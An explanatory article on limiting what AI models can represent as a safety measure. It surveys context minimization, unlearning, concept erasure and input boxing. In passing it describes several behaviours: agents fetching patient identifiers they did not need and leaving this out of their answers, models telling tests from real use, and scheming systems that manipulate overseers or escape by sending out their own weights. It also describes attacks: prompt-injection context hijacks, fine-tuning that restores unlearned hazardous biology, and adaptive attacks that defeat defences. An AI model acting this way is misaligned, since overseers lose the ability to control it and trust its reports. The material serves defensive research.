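# Limiting What an AI Model Can Represent as a Safety Measure

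## What does it mean to limit what a model can represent?

Limiting what an AI model can represent is a safety measure that keeps certain information out of a model, or removes it, so that nobody can get the model to use it. In most AI safety work, developers instead leave the information in the model and train the model to behave well with it.

An assistant booking a flight needs a name, some dates and a way to pay. It doesn't need the user's medical history, but it may have it because it handled a health question last week. *IsolateGPT* (2024), a design for keeping an assistant's apps apart, describes almost exactly this case. The user tells a health app about some symptoms and then asks for a flight, and the flight app's description requests any personal information already on record. In the ordinary set-up, where the apps share one memory, the language model passes the health data to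 the flight app. Permanently deleting the history would be a poor fix. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) points out that the same history may be appropriate to share with a doctor but not in a job application.

A developer could instruct a model that makes bookings not to reveal a user's medical facts, or could keep the model from receiving them. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) compared these two approaches. In the first design, an agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra received a made-up user profile and was told to protect whatever the task did not require. When a third party asked it questions, the agent protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. Protection fell to 45% when the third party used a single message to change the apparent situation (in one example, by claiming that aliens had invaded and the user's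 data would help save the Earth). In the second design, a separate model cut the profile down to what the task needed before the third party could say anything, and protection under the same attack was 97%. The remaining leaks depended on how well the separate model judged what the task needed, and the third party could not influence that judgment.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this kind of difference to argue more generally that capability control should be a goal separate from alignment. They define alignment as getting a model to follow human intentions and values, which depends on context because a request that suits a classroom may be illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, such as never giving detailed guidance on making a pathogen more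 lethal. They also distinguish suppression, where training hides a capability that stays in the model, from removal. Training on demonstrations or human preferences mostly suppresses capabilities. Capability control in their sense is broader than limiting what a model can represent, because it includes filters that block a finished answer.

They answer two objections. The first is that a fully aligned model would need no hard limits, to which they reply that context-dependence is itself the weak spot. The second is that knowledge in a large model is so tangled that nobody can remove one hazard without damaging general reasoning. They concede much of this, but say that making extraction harder would still stop most realistic attackers. That is probably true, but it is a weaker claim than the one in their definition, which requires that nobody can elicit the capability at all. The weaker goal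 also requires someone to specify how difficult extraction must be.

### Counting information in bits

Even without the file called "medical history", someone could infer part of a person's medical history from a request for a wheelchair at the airport gate or a calendar entry at an oncology clinic. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases for AI agents, has a category for such inferences. In one example, an agent retrieves a list of purchases it does not need, from which one can infer that the user is pregnant. Personal data can also be mixed with other details in the same document. A sample email in *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), another test of such assistants, contains both the number of bedrooms a couple wants and the date of their fertility consultation. A useful measure of what is withheld has to include what someone could infer, and information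 theory provides such a measure.

Call the safety-relevant information A. Its entropy, H(A), is the average surprise in A, in bits, for someone who knows nothing else. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Now let Z be something one can observe, in this case a representation: the numbers inside a model that carry information about its input or its training data. The conditional entropy H(A|Z) is the surprise that remains after seeing Z, and the mutual information is the difference:

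I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z)

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes mutual information as the average number of bits that one variable carries about another. Suppose A is a fair coin flip and Z is a copy of the result that is wrong one time in ten. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty about A remain once Z is known, so Z carries about 0.53 bits. A copy that is wrong half the time carries no information about A. Early limits are attractive because no processing of Z can add information about A that Z did not have. If someone's medical history never entered the assistant's working material by any route, no question can extract it.

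The information threshold is the number of bits about A below which a given harm should be infeasible. Suppose a safe opens to a code of ten coin flips and a thief gets one try. With no information, the thief succeeds once in 1,024 tries. A thief who has seen seven of the flips holds 7 bits and succeeds one time in eight. A thief with a noisy copy of all ten flips, each wrong one time in ten, holds only about 5.3 bits but succeeds more often, 35% of the time. So a threshold only makes sense for a particular harm, and it has to be low enough to cover the most useful bits an attacker might have. One can calculate this for a safe's code, but for a question like how to grow a dangerous microbe, it is hard to see what probabilities to start from, and experimenters usually measure test scores instead.

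### Where a limit can sit

Information can enter or stay in an AI system at several places, and each method acts on one or two of them.

| Place | What it holds | Methods that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The message or image the model receives | Coarsening: replacing the input with a less detailed version |
| Context | Everything the model can read during a task, including files and tool results | Context minimization: supplying only what the task needs |
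| Activations | The intermediate numbers a network computes for one input | Information bottlenecks, concept erasure, quantization (fewer bits per number) |
| Weights | The numbers that training fixes | Unlearning, quantization |
| Training data | The text or images the model learns from | Filtering before training |

Limiting what a model can represent is a loosely defined idea that covers several methods. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) make personal data less specific before it enters a travel assistant's context, so that a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area" and a list of medications becomes a food allergy if only the meals matter. Concept erasure transforms activations so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them. An information bottleneck is less selective, keeping as little information about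 the input as it can while preserving what predicts the output. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes this trade-off as low I(X;T) and high I(T;Y), where X is the input, T is the representation and Y is the output.

Limiting information in one place does not limit it elsewhere. Trimming the context hides this user's illness from the assistant but leaves the medical knowledge in its weights. Filtering medicine out of the training data reduces that knowledge but leaves the illness visible in the context. Filtering may also fail in a way that trimming does not, because, as Siddiqui and colleagues warn, a model can sometimes reconstruct removed knowledge from the harmless facts that remained.

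A newer proposal restricts the weights for one request at a time. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a weight matrix W as the product of two smaller matrices, B and A, and lets the operator choose a number g. The model then uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A, so the resulting matrix has rank at most g and the network can carry out fewer computations. An output filter, by contrast, lets the full computation run and inspects the result, so a user who samples often enough may get something past it. The operator can raise g again for a request that deserves it, which is convenient for a company that runs the model on its own servers. The restriction would not help after a leak, because anyone who has both matrices can set g to its maximum.

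### Who the limit has to stop

The least powerful adversary is a user who can only send prompts. Such a user may attempt a jailbreak, which means getting the model to do something its developer has prohibited. A hostile travel agency in the booking case is in a similar position, but it works against the user by planting instructions in material the assistant reads (a prompt injection). Prompts are often enough to succeed. In tests described in the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

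Someone who holds a model's weights can do far more than someone who can only send it prompts. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that anyone can change the weights and activations of an open-weight model without restriction, while users of a closed model can at most fine-tune it (train it further) through the provider's service. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain material, to hazardous biology in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. After the method with the best overall score, accuracy was 26%, about what guessing would give on four options. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it to 28%, while the best attack that altered activations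 or weights raised it to 66%. Anyone limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but sixteen or fewer steps of fine-tuning could bring it back.

The third adversary is the model itself, if its aims are bad. Refusal training does not protect against this adversary, because it governs what the model tells a user, and the model needs no jailbreak to use what is in its own weights or context. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post by Mateusz published by the research group Convergence Analysis, looks for capability bounds that would hold even if a system were scheming, meaning that it works against its operators while appearing to cooperate. The post describes two thresholds, one that a system must exceed to be worth having and one that it must stay under to be safe. A model for drug research, for instance, could do without knowledge of politics that would help it manipulate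 people. The post presents the idea that there is room between the thresholds as a conjecture, and grants that useful and dangerous capabilities are hard to separate in many fields. Knowledge metering and input boxing, two proposals for rationing what a very capable system can learn, also target this adversary.

Testing is also harder when the model itself may be the problem. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Even when a model has no bad aims, its outputs can be a poor guide to what it has accessed. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave medical agents tasks that required no patient identifiers. Under the strictest written policy, three of the five models still sometimes fetched identifiers, and 48 to 93% of those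 retrievals, depending on the model, did not show in the final answer.

### Attacks designed around the defence

Much of the relevant experience comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no change, but the classifier gets it wrong. Attackers usually find one by computing the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error changes with each pixel, and adjusting the pixels in small steps that increase the error.

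A defence can defeat this search without making the classifier any more robust. Suppose it rounds every pixel to a handful of levels. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero and the search stalls, even though the images that fool the classifier still exist. This is called gradient obfuscation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found it in seven of nine defences from a single conference, and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. To attack defences that use rounding, they ran the defended model forwards unchanged, but computed slopes backwards as if the rounding step changed nothing. They also list symptoms of obfuscation, such as an attacker without access to the model's internals doing better than one with access. Quantization and coarsened inputs both involve rounding, so anyone claiming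 that they make a model robust must first rule out gradient obfuscation.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models with such attacks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that rely on careful prompting let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. Few of the 12 try to withhold information, so the failure rate may not apply to bottlenecks or data filtering. Still, a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that any defence works.

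### Two tests for any limit

Two questions apply to every method from here on. Does the limit survive an adaptive attack? And what useful ability does it cost? Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, write them as a pair of conditions. Leaving out a term for numerical precision, these are:

loss of useful skills ≤ ε, and max M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ

Here θ is the edited model, a is an attack the adversary has the resources to carry out, f is a question format, and M_f is the score on the forbidden task. The maximum is taken over all such attacks and formats, so the edit fails if any one attack succeeds in any format. When they tried to delete the ability to program in Perl, they allowed pass rates in Python and Bash, two neighbouring languages, to fall by less than 0.10 each. No method they tried, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, durably removed a capability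 while leaving neighbouring ones intact.

An attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so no edit to the weights can make it impossible to recover what was removed. Proud and Fram therefore ask for protection against attackers up to a given budget. Nasr and colleagues are stricter and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could beat it in a day, so a limit could meet Proud and Fram's standard and still fail theirs.

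The two questions need to be answered together. An agent that refuses every task never exposes any data, which is why Zhang and colleagues also report exposure among completed tasks only. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, one unlearning method held up fairly well under tampering, with accuracy on hazardous biology reaching only 36%. But that model's score on open-ended conversation had dropped from 0.78 to 0.12, and it struggled to write fluently. The loss of ability is not always so large. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025), a Llama 2 chat model with a bottleneck inserted between its layers performed close to the original model on several standard benchmarks. Under ActAdd, an attack that alters activations, it refused almost every harmful instruction and answered about 70% of the harmless ones, doing better on both than the model without the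 bottleneck.

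## Can a lack of information contain a very capable system?

Some researchers have proposed controlling a very capable AI system, even one with bad aims, by keeping information from it. The system cannot carry out a plan that depends on facts it lacks, however well it reasons. If this works, the operators can use the system without having to understand its motives.

### A learner that knows almost nothing

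*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, sets out the most detailed plan of this kind. Drexler considers a situation in which AI systems can already build AI systems better than themselves, nobody understands how they work inside, companies will use them anyway, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligent agent safe. He wants to get useful work out of such systems in the meantime.

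Drexler's first step is distillation. He would use a system that can improve other AI systems to make one smaller, whereas developers would normally use it to make them smarter. The smaller system must still be able to pass a wide range of tests after studying suitable material. He measures size by minimum description length (the "MDL" of the title), which is roughly the length of the shortest description that fully specifies the system. Because the system studies before it is tested, it doesn't need to know any of the subjects beforehand, and storing anything it could learn later would make it larger than necessary.

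Distillation would drop vocabulary, for example, because a dictionary is bulky and easy to teach. The learner could not get it back by thinking hard, because it could not work out from logic or mathematics whether to reconstruct a dictionary of Chinese, English or Klingon. The same goes for most of biology, and for any chemistry that depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Roughly, mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science would remain. Specific plans for acting on the outside world should disappear too, since they contain a lot of facts about that world.

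A hostile system might hide a plan inside a structure that the tests require. Drexler answers that distillation can build a new, compact structure to do the same job, so developers can discard the old one without understanding it. This only works if the system doing the distilling is not hostile. He assumes that developers can start before dangerous agents appear or restart from an earlier saved version.

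The second step is knowledge metering, in which operators give each copy of the empty learner a controlled and audited course in one speciality, such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft. A copy that designs aircraft learns physics and engineering but no politics. A second round of distillation can then remove whatever the speciality doesn't need, including the ability to learn.

But tasks also carry information. A long series of engineering requests would reveal a good deal about the people making them. So in the third step, the operators save a checkpoint of the specialist's state and start every task from it. That way, the specialist retains nothing from earlier tasks. Drexler would relax this rule when it is useful to accumulate some results, which would be kept in a compact standard form, such as a theorem or a circuit. In his example of an engineering system, a separate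 component keeps a catalogue of past designs.

The weak point is metering information, because to keep a fact from a system, the operators also have to withhold everything from which the system could infer it. Drexler thinks the limits of inference will sometimes be clear, but concedes that for informal knowledge of the world they may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". He also accepts that a combination of harmless specialist systems could have dangerous abilities that none has alone, so his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves. In its announcement of the report, FHI called the range of safe applications an open question.

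Four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) put the basic principle more firmly. If information is absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, it will be absent from its internal state and its outputs. One component cannot pass another information that it does not have, however they encode their messages. Inference blurs these boundaries "only within limits", since nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. That example is surely right, but it is extreme. The principle doesn't settle whether a system that knows materials science and has seen the specifications for a hundred aircraft parts could work out which of them are for missiles. Operators would face many questions like this one.

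Drexler also acknowledges in the 2019 report that the method doesn't suit every task. A good translation system needs to know about sport, cultural references and human motives, so limiting its knowledge would make it worse. For tasks like this, Drexler would restrict the system's task rather than its knowledge: a translator takes in text and puts out text, however much it knows. That may well be safe, but it depends on training having produced a system that only translates. Limiting knowledge was attractive because the limit would hold even if training had gone wrong.

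It is also unclear whether anyone could distil out a large language model's learning ability without its knowledge, or the reverse, because the model gets much of its ability to pick up new tasks from the same human text that gives it its knowledge. Drexler pointed out in 2015 that machine learning already kept the two apart, since a network begins as a short program and gets its content from data, but this description fits large language models less well.

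### Putting a number on ignorance

Input boxing is an attempt to turn the same idea into an inequality. Let I_T be the number of bits that an agent has about its environment at time T. This is the information it started with, plus what it has taken in since, minus what it has used up. Suppose that some outcome X, such as escaping from the computers it runs on, requires at least I_X bits about the environment. Then the agent cannot bring about X as long as

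I_T < I_X

The argument does not depend on how intelligent the agent is. It assumes that the agent reasons perfectly and extracts everything its data imply, and concludes that the agent still cannot escape if the data contain too little information. Supporters admit that restricting the data would be hard in practice, because even a cheap camera can pick up vibrations from nearby voices. They suggest narrower uses, such as running dangerous tests inside the box. Another idea is to delay information by a day, which would make an agent much worse at exploiting a stock market.

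The mathematical support comes from control theory. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room before it acts, which makes it a closed-loop controller. A heater on a timer acts blind, or open-loop. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much the measurement can be worth. Write S for the state of the system under control and C for the state of the controller, so that I(S;C) is the information the controller has gathered. Their theorem is

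ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(S;C)

where ΔH_closed is the fall in the system's entropy when the controller can observe it, and ΔH_open is the largest fall that a blind controller could achieve. Each bit observed buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without checking the switch, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards, so its entropy doesn't fall. If the controller checks first, it gains 1 bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off, which removes 1 bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the information gained and the entropy removed both fall to about 0.53 bits, the same as for the noisy copy of a coin flip.

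If we add a third action that forces the switch off whatever its position, the controller no longer needs to observe the switch. This is consistent with the theorem, since ΔH_open is now 1 bit, but the example shows that the bound covers only the advantage an agent gets from observing. An agent with powerful enough actions can do a lot while knowing very little. For example, setting off a weapon takes almost no information about the people it will hit.

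An agent does not use up every piece of information it acts on. In the switch example it does, because a record of the switch's earlier position is worthless once the switch is off. But an agent that has memorised the code to a door can use it again. For facts that stay true, subtracting "used" information would underestimate what the agent knows.

### One guess and many guesses

The sum for the thief at the safe works for a code of any length. Suppose the code to a door is 20 random binary digits, and the agent receives a message about it that is k binary digits long. However cleverly someone designs the message, a single guess succeeds with probability at most

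2^−(20−k)

There are 2^20 equally likely codes, so with no message the agent has about a one in a million chance of guessing the right one. A message of k binary digits can take only 2^k different values, so the agent can have at most 2^k different guesses ready. With 15 digits, its chance is 1 in 32. Greater intelligence can't improve these odds, which is what input boxing requires.

Here k is the length of the message, not the mutual information, which is only an average. A clerk who reads out the whole code on three days in four and stays silent on the fourth gives the agent 15 bits on average, but the agent opens the door 75% of the time. (Fano's inequality gives a bound that does hold for averages, and it is much weaker.)

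If the agent can guess more than once and knows 15 of the 20 digits, it can try all 32 remaining codes. It doesn't have to learn anything from its failures, because the door opens as soon as one guess is right. Restricting what the agent observes no longer helps, so someone has to restrict how often it can act. Even with no information about the code, an agent that made a thousand guesses a second would try every possible code in under 18 minutes.

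Feedback weakens containment further. If the lock indicates whether each guess is too high or too low, the agent needs at most six tries to find the right code among its 32. Drexler's restarts would only partly prevent this. An agent that forgets every failure and picks at random from the 32 codes still has a 64% chance of getting in within 32 tries. An agent that behaved identically after every restart would be safer, because it would repeat the same wrong guess forever, but operators who want varied answers would probably add some randomness.

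### A short password and a long message

A few extra bits of information can greatly increase the harm a system can do, which makes input boxing less reassuring. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the output is all zeros. A sender who has to guess controls, on average, about a billionth of a bit of the output per attempt. A sender who has observed the password controls all million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of control.

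Even one bit of information can greatly increase how much a sender can convey. For example, a channel might carry million-bit messages but pass either only the even-numbered ones or only the odd-numbered ones, with equal probability. A sender who doesn't know which kind will pass can convey about half a million bits per use, while one who knows can convey almost the full million.

The password example seems to contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem but doesn't, because the theorem measures how much entropy falls. Entropy falls whenever a system becomes more predictable, and an output of all zeros is perfectly predictable, so by that measure a sender who gets the password wrong does as well as one who gets it right. The theorem would still hold if a wrong password left a random output unchanged, because of how it defines the blind baseline. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of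 control systems* defines it as the best a blind controller could do from any starting distribution, including one where the password is certain to be the one the controller sends. That baseline is already a million bits, so another 50 make little difference. Containment depends on whether an agent can steer events towards an outcome of its own choosing, and the theorem does not limit that to one bit per bit observed.

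Supporters of input boxing reply that a password is valuable only because it lets the agent unlock or gather more information, which a boxed agent would not get either. At any given moment, they argue, the password can be worth no more than the bits in it plus what the agent already knew.

This is a reasonable reply if the password opens an archive. In the example, however, the sender chooses the million bits, sends them out, and doesn't need to observe anything afterwards. A boxed AI system might already have something worth sending, such as a copy of its own weights. One can still defend the inequality I_T < I_X by saying that this escape requires the 50 bits of the password, but the inequality is much less useful as a safety margin if I_X can be tiny when the outcome is enormous. To know how low to set the limit, the operators would first have to find the route to disaster that requires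 the fewest bits.

Even in the case of the archive, the reply assumes that the system gets no follow-up information, which would make it much less useful. Anyone using a system for complicated work will want to answer its questions, correct its mistakes and tell it how its suggestions turned out. A system that designs drugs, for example, would propose a molecule, receive the laboratory's results and propose a better one. Without follow-up information, the system gets one briefing and gives one answer. That might be fine for proving theorems, where a simple program can check the answer, but most other uses depend on further interaction.

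A compromise would be to allow follow-up information in general and withhold only the hazardous part, which is presumably small. Supporters suggest this themselves and accept that it would mean giving up the guarantee. Someone would have to decide which information is hazardous, and would again face Drexler's problem of judging what a system could infer.

### Working out what nobody provided

Entropy doesn't measure how hard something is to compute. If someone publishes the product of two large prime numbers, then in information-theoretic terms they have published the primes, because the product determines them. Finding them may still take impractically long. So an agent's data can contain a fact that the agent doesn't yet know, and with enough computing power the agent can learn it without observing anything new. In an extreme version of this worry, an agent that has talked to a programmer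 for a while searches through simulations of possible worlds, finds one that fits the conversation, and uses it to predict what the programmer will do.

This suggests rationing the results of computation, or "logical information", as well as data. In one scheme, an agent looks for a plan, such as a cure for cancer, and a human decides whether to approve it. The agent may ask to run any calculation and store the result. Before each one, an overseer estimates how much the result would help in predicting the human's responses, and vetoes the calculation if it would help too much. This is meant to let the agent apply its full ability to cancer while leaving it unable to model the human, and therefore to manipulate them. The overseer has to be at least as good at prediction as the agent. Then any stored results that let the agent predict the human would also let the overseer do so, and the overseer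 would have vetoed a calculation before that point.

The scheme fails in several ways. The vetoes leak information, because the agent learns from each decision whether the calculation has something to do with the human. An overseer that can already predict the human perfectly will approve everything, since no calculation can improve its predictions. As the store of results grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and with more time it may find that old, approved results reveal more about the human than it had thought. An approved calculation could even be a capable agent that searches for mistakes in the overseer's predictions.

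Measuring the leak in bits can also miss the information that matters for manipulation. Suppose the human answers either "yes", or "no" with an explanation. The agent could become nearly certain which plans will get a yes while becoming less certain how the human would word a refusal. The total entropy might not fall at all, so an overseer that watches only the total would miss that the agent had learned which plans the human will approve.

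Better engineering might fix some of these faults, but it is harder to see how it could fix the conflict with usefulness. A useful plan is roughly one that people would approve of if they understood it, so a search for useful plans is also a search for information about what people approve of. A strict overseer would have to veto that search. It might also veto a faster way to invert matrices, because that would help in predicting almost anything, including people. A more lenient overseer could allow some information about the human's responses, but the agent could then use that information to look for plans that manipulate the human.

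### Leaving out people

Drexler's specialists partly avoid this conflict, because one can specify a theorem or a circuit without describing anyone's preferences. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for much more practical research on such systems. They define a human model as any model of what people prefer, what they approve of, or how they think. Most approaches to AI safety at the time relied on human models because they trained systems on human judgements.

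Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a system's work is harder to check if the system models humans. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and the design looks good to inspectors. If the system knows nothing about people, the design probably is good. But if it has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the system has fitted it to the inspectors. They describe this as an increase in the mutual information between the system's outputs and the process meant to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. They compare it to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers, which makes the student's mark a worse guide to how well they know the subject. Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem completely. Developers who keep rejecting designs that look bad, and changing the system until its designs look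 good, will still select to some extent for designs that fool them, though this pressure is weaker than when the system itself fits its designs to the inspectors.

They also worry that a programming error could reverse a system's objective, which would probably be less terrible if the objective concerned only puzzles than if it was human welfare. A good model of human psychology would also help a misbehaving system hide what it was doing or exploit its supervisors' mistakes.

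Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to get useful work from a system that knows nothing about people, because someone has to turn a vague human wish into a precise task without the system's help. They also note that even abstract tasks reveal something about people, since a set of puzzles contains information about whoever designed it, and that systems with human models may perform better. They don't regard their case as decisive, but they think developers should decide early whether to model humans, because human modelling should be done either very well or not at all.

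The strongest objection is that a strict ban on human models would rule out human oversight, which may improve safety more than the ban would. When people inspect a system's reasoning and correct it, the system learns about people from the corrections. Drexler moved toward allowing human models in his 2019 report, which recommends training models on large collections of text and video to predict what people would approve of, and using them to check the plans of other systems. Whether that is wise depends largely on whether one expects the predictor to act only as a checker, and Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned about what happens if it doesn't.

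Developers train today's language models on human writing, which mostly rules out containing them by withholding information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI system trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Filtering the training data can remove a subject such as virology, but it could hardly remove people, who wrote nearly all of the data and are the subject of much of it.

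## What does information theory guarantee, and at what price?

Information theory offers some guarantees that hold however capable the attacker is, because they are theorems. No computation can recover information that a representation has lost, and anyone who has only a fraction of a bit of information about a fact will often guess it wrong. But the theorems have conditions that real systems often fail to meet, and keeping a leak small can mean removing much of the information that made the system useful.

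### Lost information stays lost

As before, A is the safety-relevant information and Z is a representation, which the model computes from an input X. An attacker takes Z and computes something from it, W. If Z is the attacker's only source of information about A, the data-processing inequality guarantees that

I(W;A) ≤ I(Z;A)

W can come from any computation, including one that a far more capable model runs for a year. If a developer has shown that Z carries only 0.1 bits of information about A, no adaptive attack on Z can extract more.

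The guarantee depends heavily on Z being the only source available. Suppose A is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Someone tosses a fair coin, writes the result on one card, and writes on a second card whether the coin agrees with the answer, counting heads as yes. Neither card alone carries any information about A, but anyone with both can work out the answer. Similarly, a hospital record number reveals little about a patient's diagnosis until someone obtains the hospital's index.

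A guarantee about Z covers only attackers who have no other information relevant to A. People who attack language models have textbooks, search engines and other models. A developer can allow for this by calculating I(Z;A|S), the information Z adds about A for someone who already has side information S, but only if they know what S is. The guarantee also fails if A reaches the output by a route that bypasses Z.

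### From bits to guesses

Fano's inequality converts leaked bits into a limit on guessing. Suppose A is equally likely to be yes or no, and let e be the probability that someone who sees Z guesses wrong. Then

h(e) ≥ 1 − I(Z;A)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e) is the binary entropy, meaning the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If 0.1 bits leak, h(e) has to be at least 0.9, which means that e is at least 0.316. So no guesser can be right more than about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who sees nothing.

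A guesser with 0.1 bits of information about a fair bit can be right 68.4% of the time. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) gives the general formula: a copy of a fair bit with error probability q carries 1 − h(q) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. A copy that is wrong 31.6% of the time therefore carries 0.1 bits. The guesser's advantage over chance falls roughly with the square root of the leak, so with 0.001 bits, a hundredth as much, a guesser can still be right 52% of the time.

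For a secret with K equally likely values, a slightly looser form of the inequality is

e ≥ 1 − (I(Z;A) + 1) / log₂ K

For the clerk who leaks 15 bits of a 20-digit code on average, this formula gives a minimum failure rate of 20% for an agent with one guess. The true failure rate is 25%, so the limit is fairly close here.

Attackers don't always need an exact answer; a burglar might only need to know roughly when a house is empty. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) proved in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* that mutual information limits this kind of inference too. An explicit function of I(Z;A) limits how much Z can help an attacker, whatever penalty the attacker assigns to mistakes, as long as that penalty has a maximum.

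### Small leaks can add up

Suppose a system gives ten replies. One, chosen at random, states a one-bit fact, and the other nine are blank. Someone who sees only one reply learns the fact one time in ten, so each reply carries 0.1 bits, but seeing all ten reveals the whole bit.

Other sets of ten leaks behave differently. If each reply is an independent copy of the fact that is wrong 31.6% of the time, a majority vote over ten replies is right about 88% of the time. If the system repeats the same noisy copy ten times, the total stays at 0.1 bits. And the two cards with the coin toss carry zero bits each but one bit together, so the sum of the separate leaks isn't even an upper limit. The correct sum for two replies is

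I(Z₁,Z₂;A) = I(Z₁;A) + I(Z₂;A|Z₁)

where the last term is what the second reply adds for someone who has already seen the first. An auditor who measures each reply separately misses that term.

### An average can hide full disclosure

An average leak of 0.1 bits could mean that every reply is slightly informative, or that nine inputs in ten reveal nothing and the tenth reveals the whole fact. In the second case, someone who sends inputs at random would guess right 55% of the time, which looks safer than the 68% that Fano's inequality allows. But an attacker who discovers which inputs work (perhaps requests in a rare language) will send only those and be right every time. To protect against an attacker who chooses the inputs, a developer needs to know the largest leak for any input, which in this case is the full bit.

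Mutual information can rank the more dangerous of two leaks as the smaller one. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses an example with a random 64-bit key. One system reveals the entire key if its last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise outputs a 1. Another system always reveals the first nine bits. The first system leaks about 8.2 bits on average and the second leaks 9, so the first looks slightly safer. But a thief has at least a one in eight chance of getting the key from the first system, and only a one in 2^55 chance with the second.

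Issa and colleagues propose a stricter measure, maximal leakage, which is never smaller than mutual information. It measures the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise an attacker's chance of correctly guessing anything about the secret. A maximal leakage of ℓ bits means that this factor is at most 2^ℓ. For deterministic systems like these two, maximal leakage equals the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. This is about 61 bits for the first system and 9 for the second, so the measure correctly ranks the first as leakier.

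Even maximal leakage averages over outputs. For the yes-or-no fact, a copy that is wrong 31.6% of the time leaks 0.45 bits by this measure, while a system that states the fact one time in ten leaks only 0.14, because a guesser does better on average with the noisy copy. A developer who cannot accept even a rare full disclosure would need a measure based on the worst single output, such as local differential privacy.

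### What perfect erasure costs

Reducing a leak to zero has a price, because removing A from a representation also removes whatever is bound up with A. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives this price in bits. Z depends on A only through X, so the information that Z keeps about X splits into two parts:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

The second part is what Z reveals about X to someone who already knows A. It cannot exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Perfect erasure means I(Z;A) = 0, so it leaves at most H(X|A) bits about X. A representation that keeps u bits about X has to leak

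I(Z;A) ≥ u − H(X|A)

If an archive holds eight articles, four of them hazardous, and a request is equally likely to concern any of the eight, identifying the requested article takes 3 bits. Knowing whether it is hazardous supplies 1 bit, so the remaining uncertainty, H(X|A), is 2 bits. Perfect erasure can therefore preserve at most 2 of the 3 bits, and a developer who wants to keep 2.5 must leak at least 0.5 bits about whether the article is hazardous.

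| What the representation records | Bits kept about the article | Bits leaked about the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The article | 3 | 1 |
| Only a pair, made of one hazardous and one harmless article | 2 | 0 |
| The article half the time, otherwise the pair | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| The article five times in six, otherwise nothing | 2.5 | 0.83 |

*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) derives limits for the whole range of u. The best possible method leaks at least u − H(X|A) bits and at most u × I(A;X)/H(X) bits, which is between 0.5 and 0.83 bits when u is 2.5. The method in the third row of the table achieves the lower limit, but it does so by revealing the article completely half the time, so the average again hides full disclosures.

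Perfect erasure can preserve the full H(X|A) bits even when the groups don't match, because randomness can make up for the mismatch. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* is too pessimistic in concluding that the groups must match, so that their members can be paired off. Suppose only two of the eight articles are hazardous. Each of the six harmless articles is replaced with its own number from 1 to 6, the first hazardous article with a random number from 1 to 3, and the second with a random number from 4 to 6. All six numbers are equally likely in both groups, so the number reveals nothing about the hazard. It still carries the full H(X|A) bits of information about the article, which is about 2.19 bits here.

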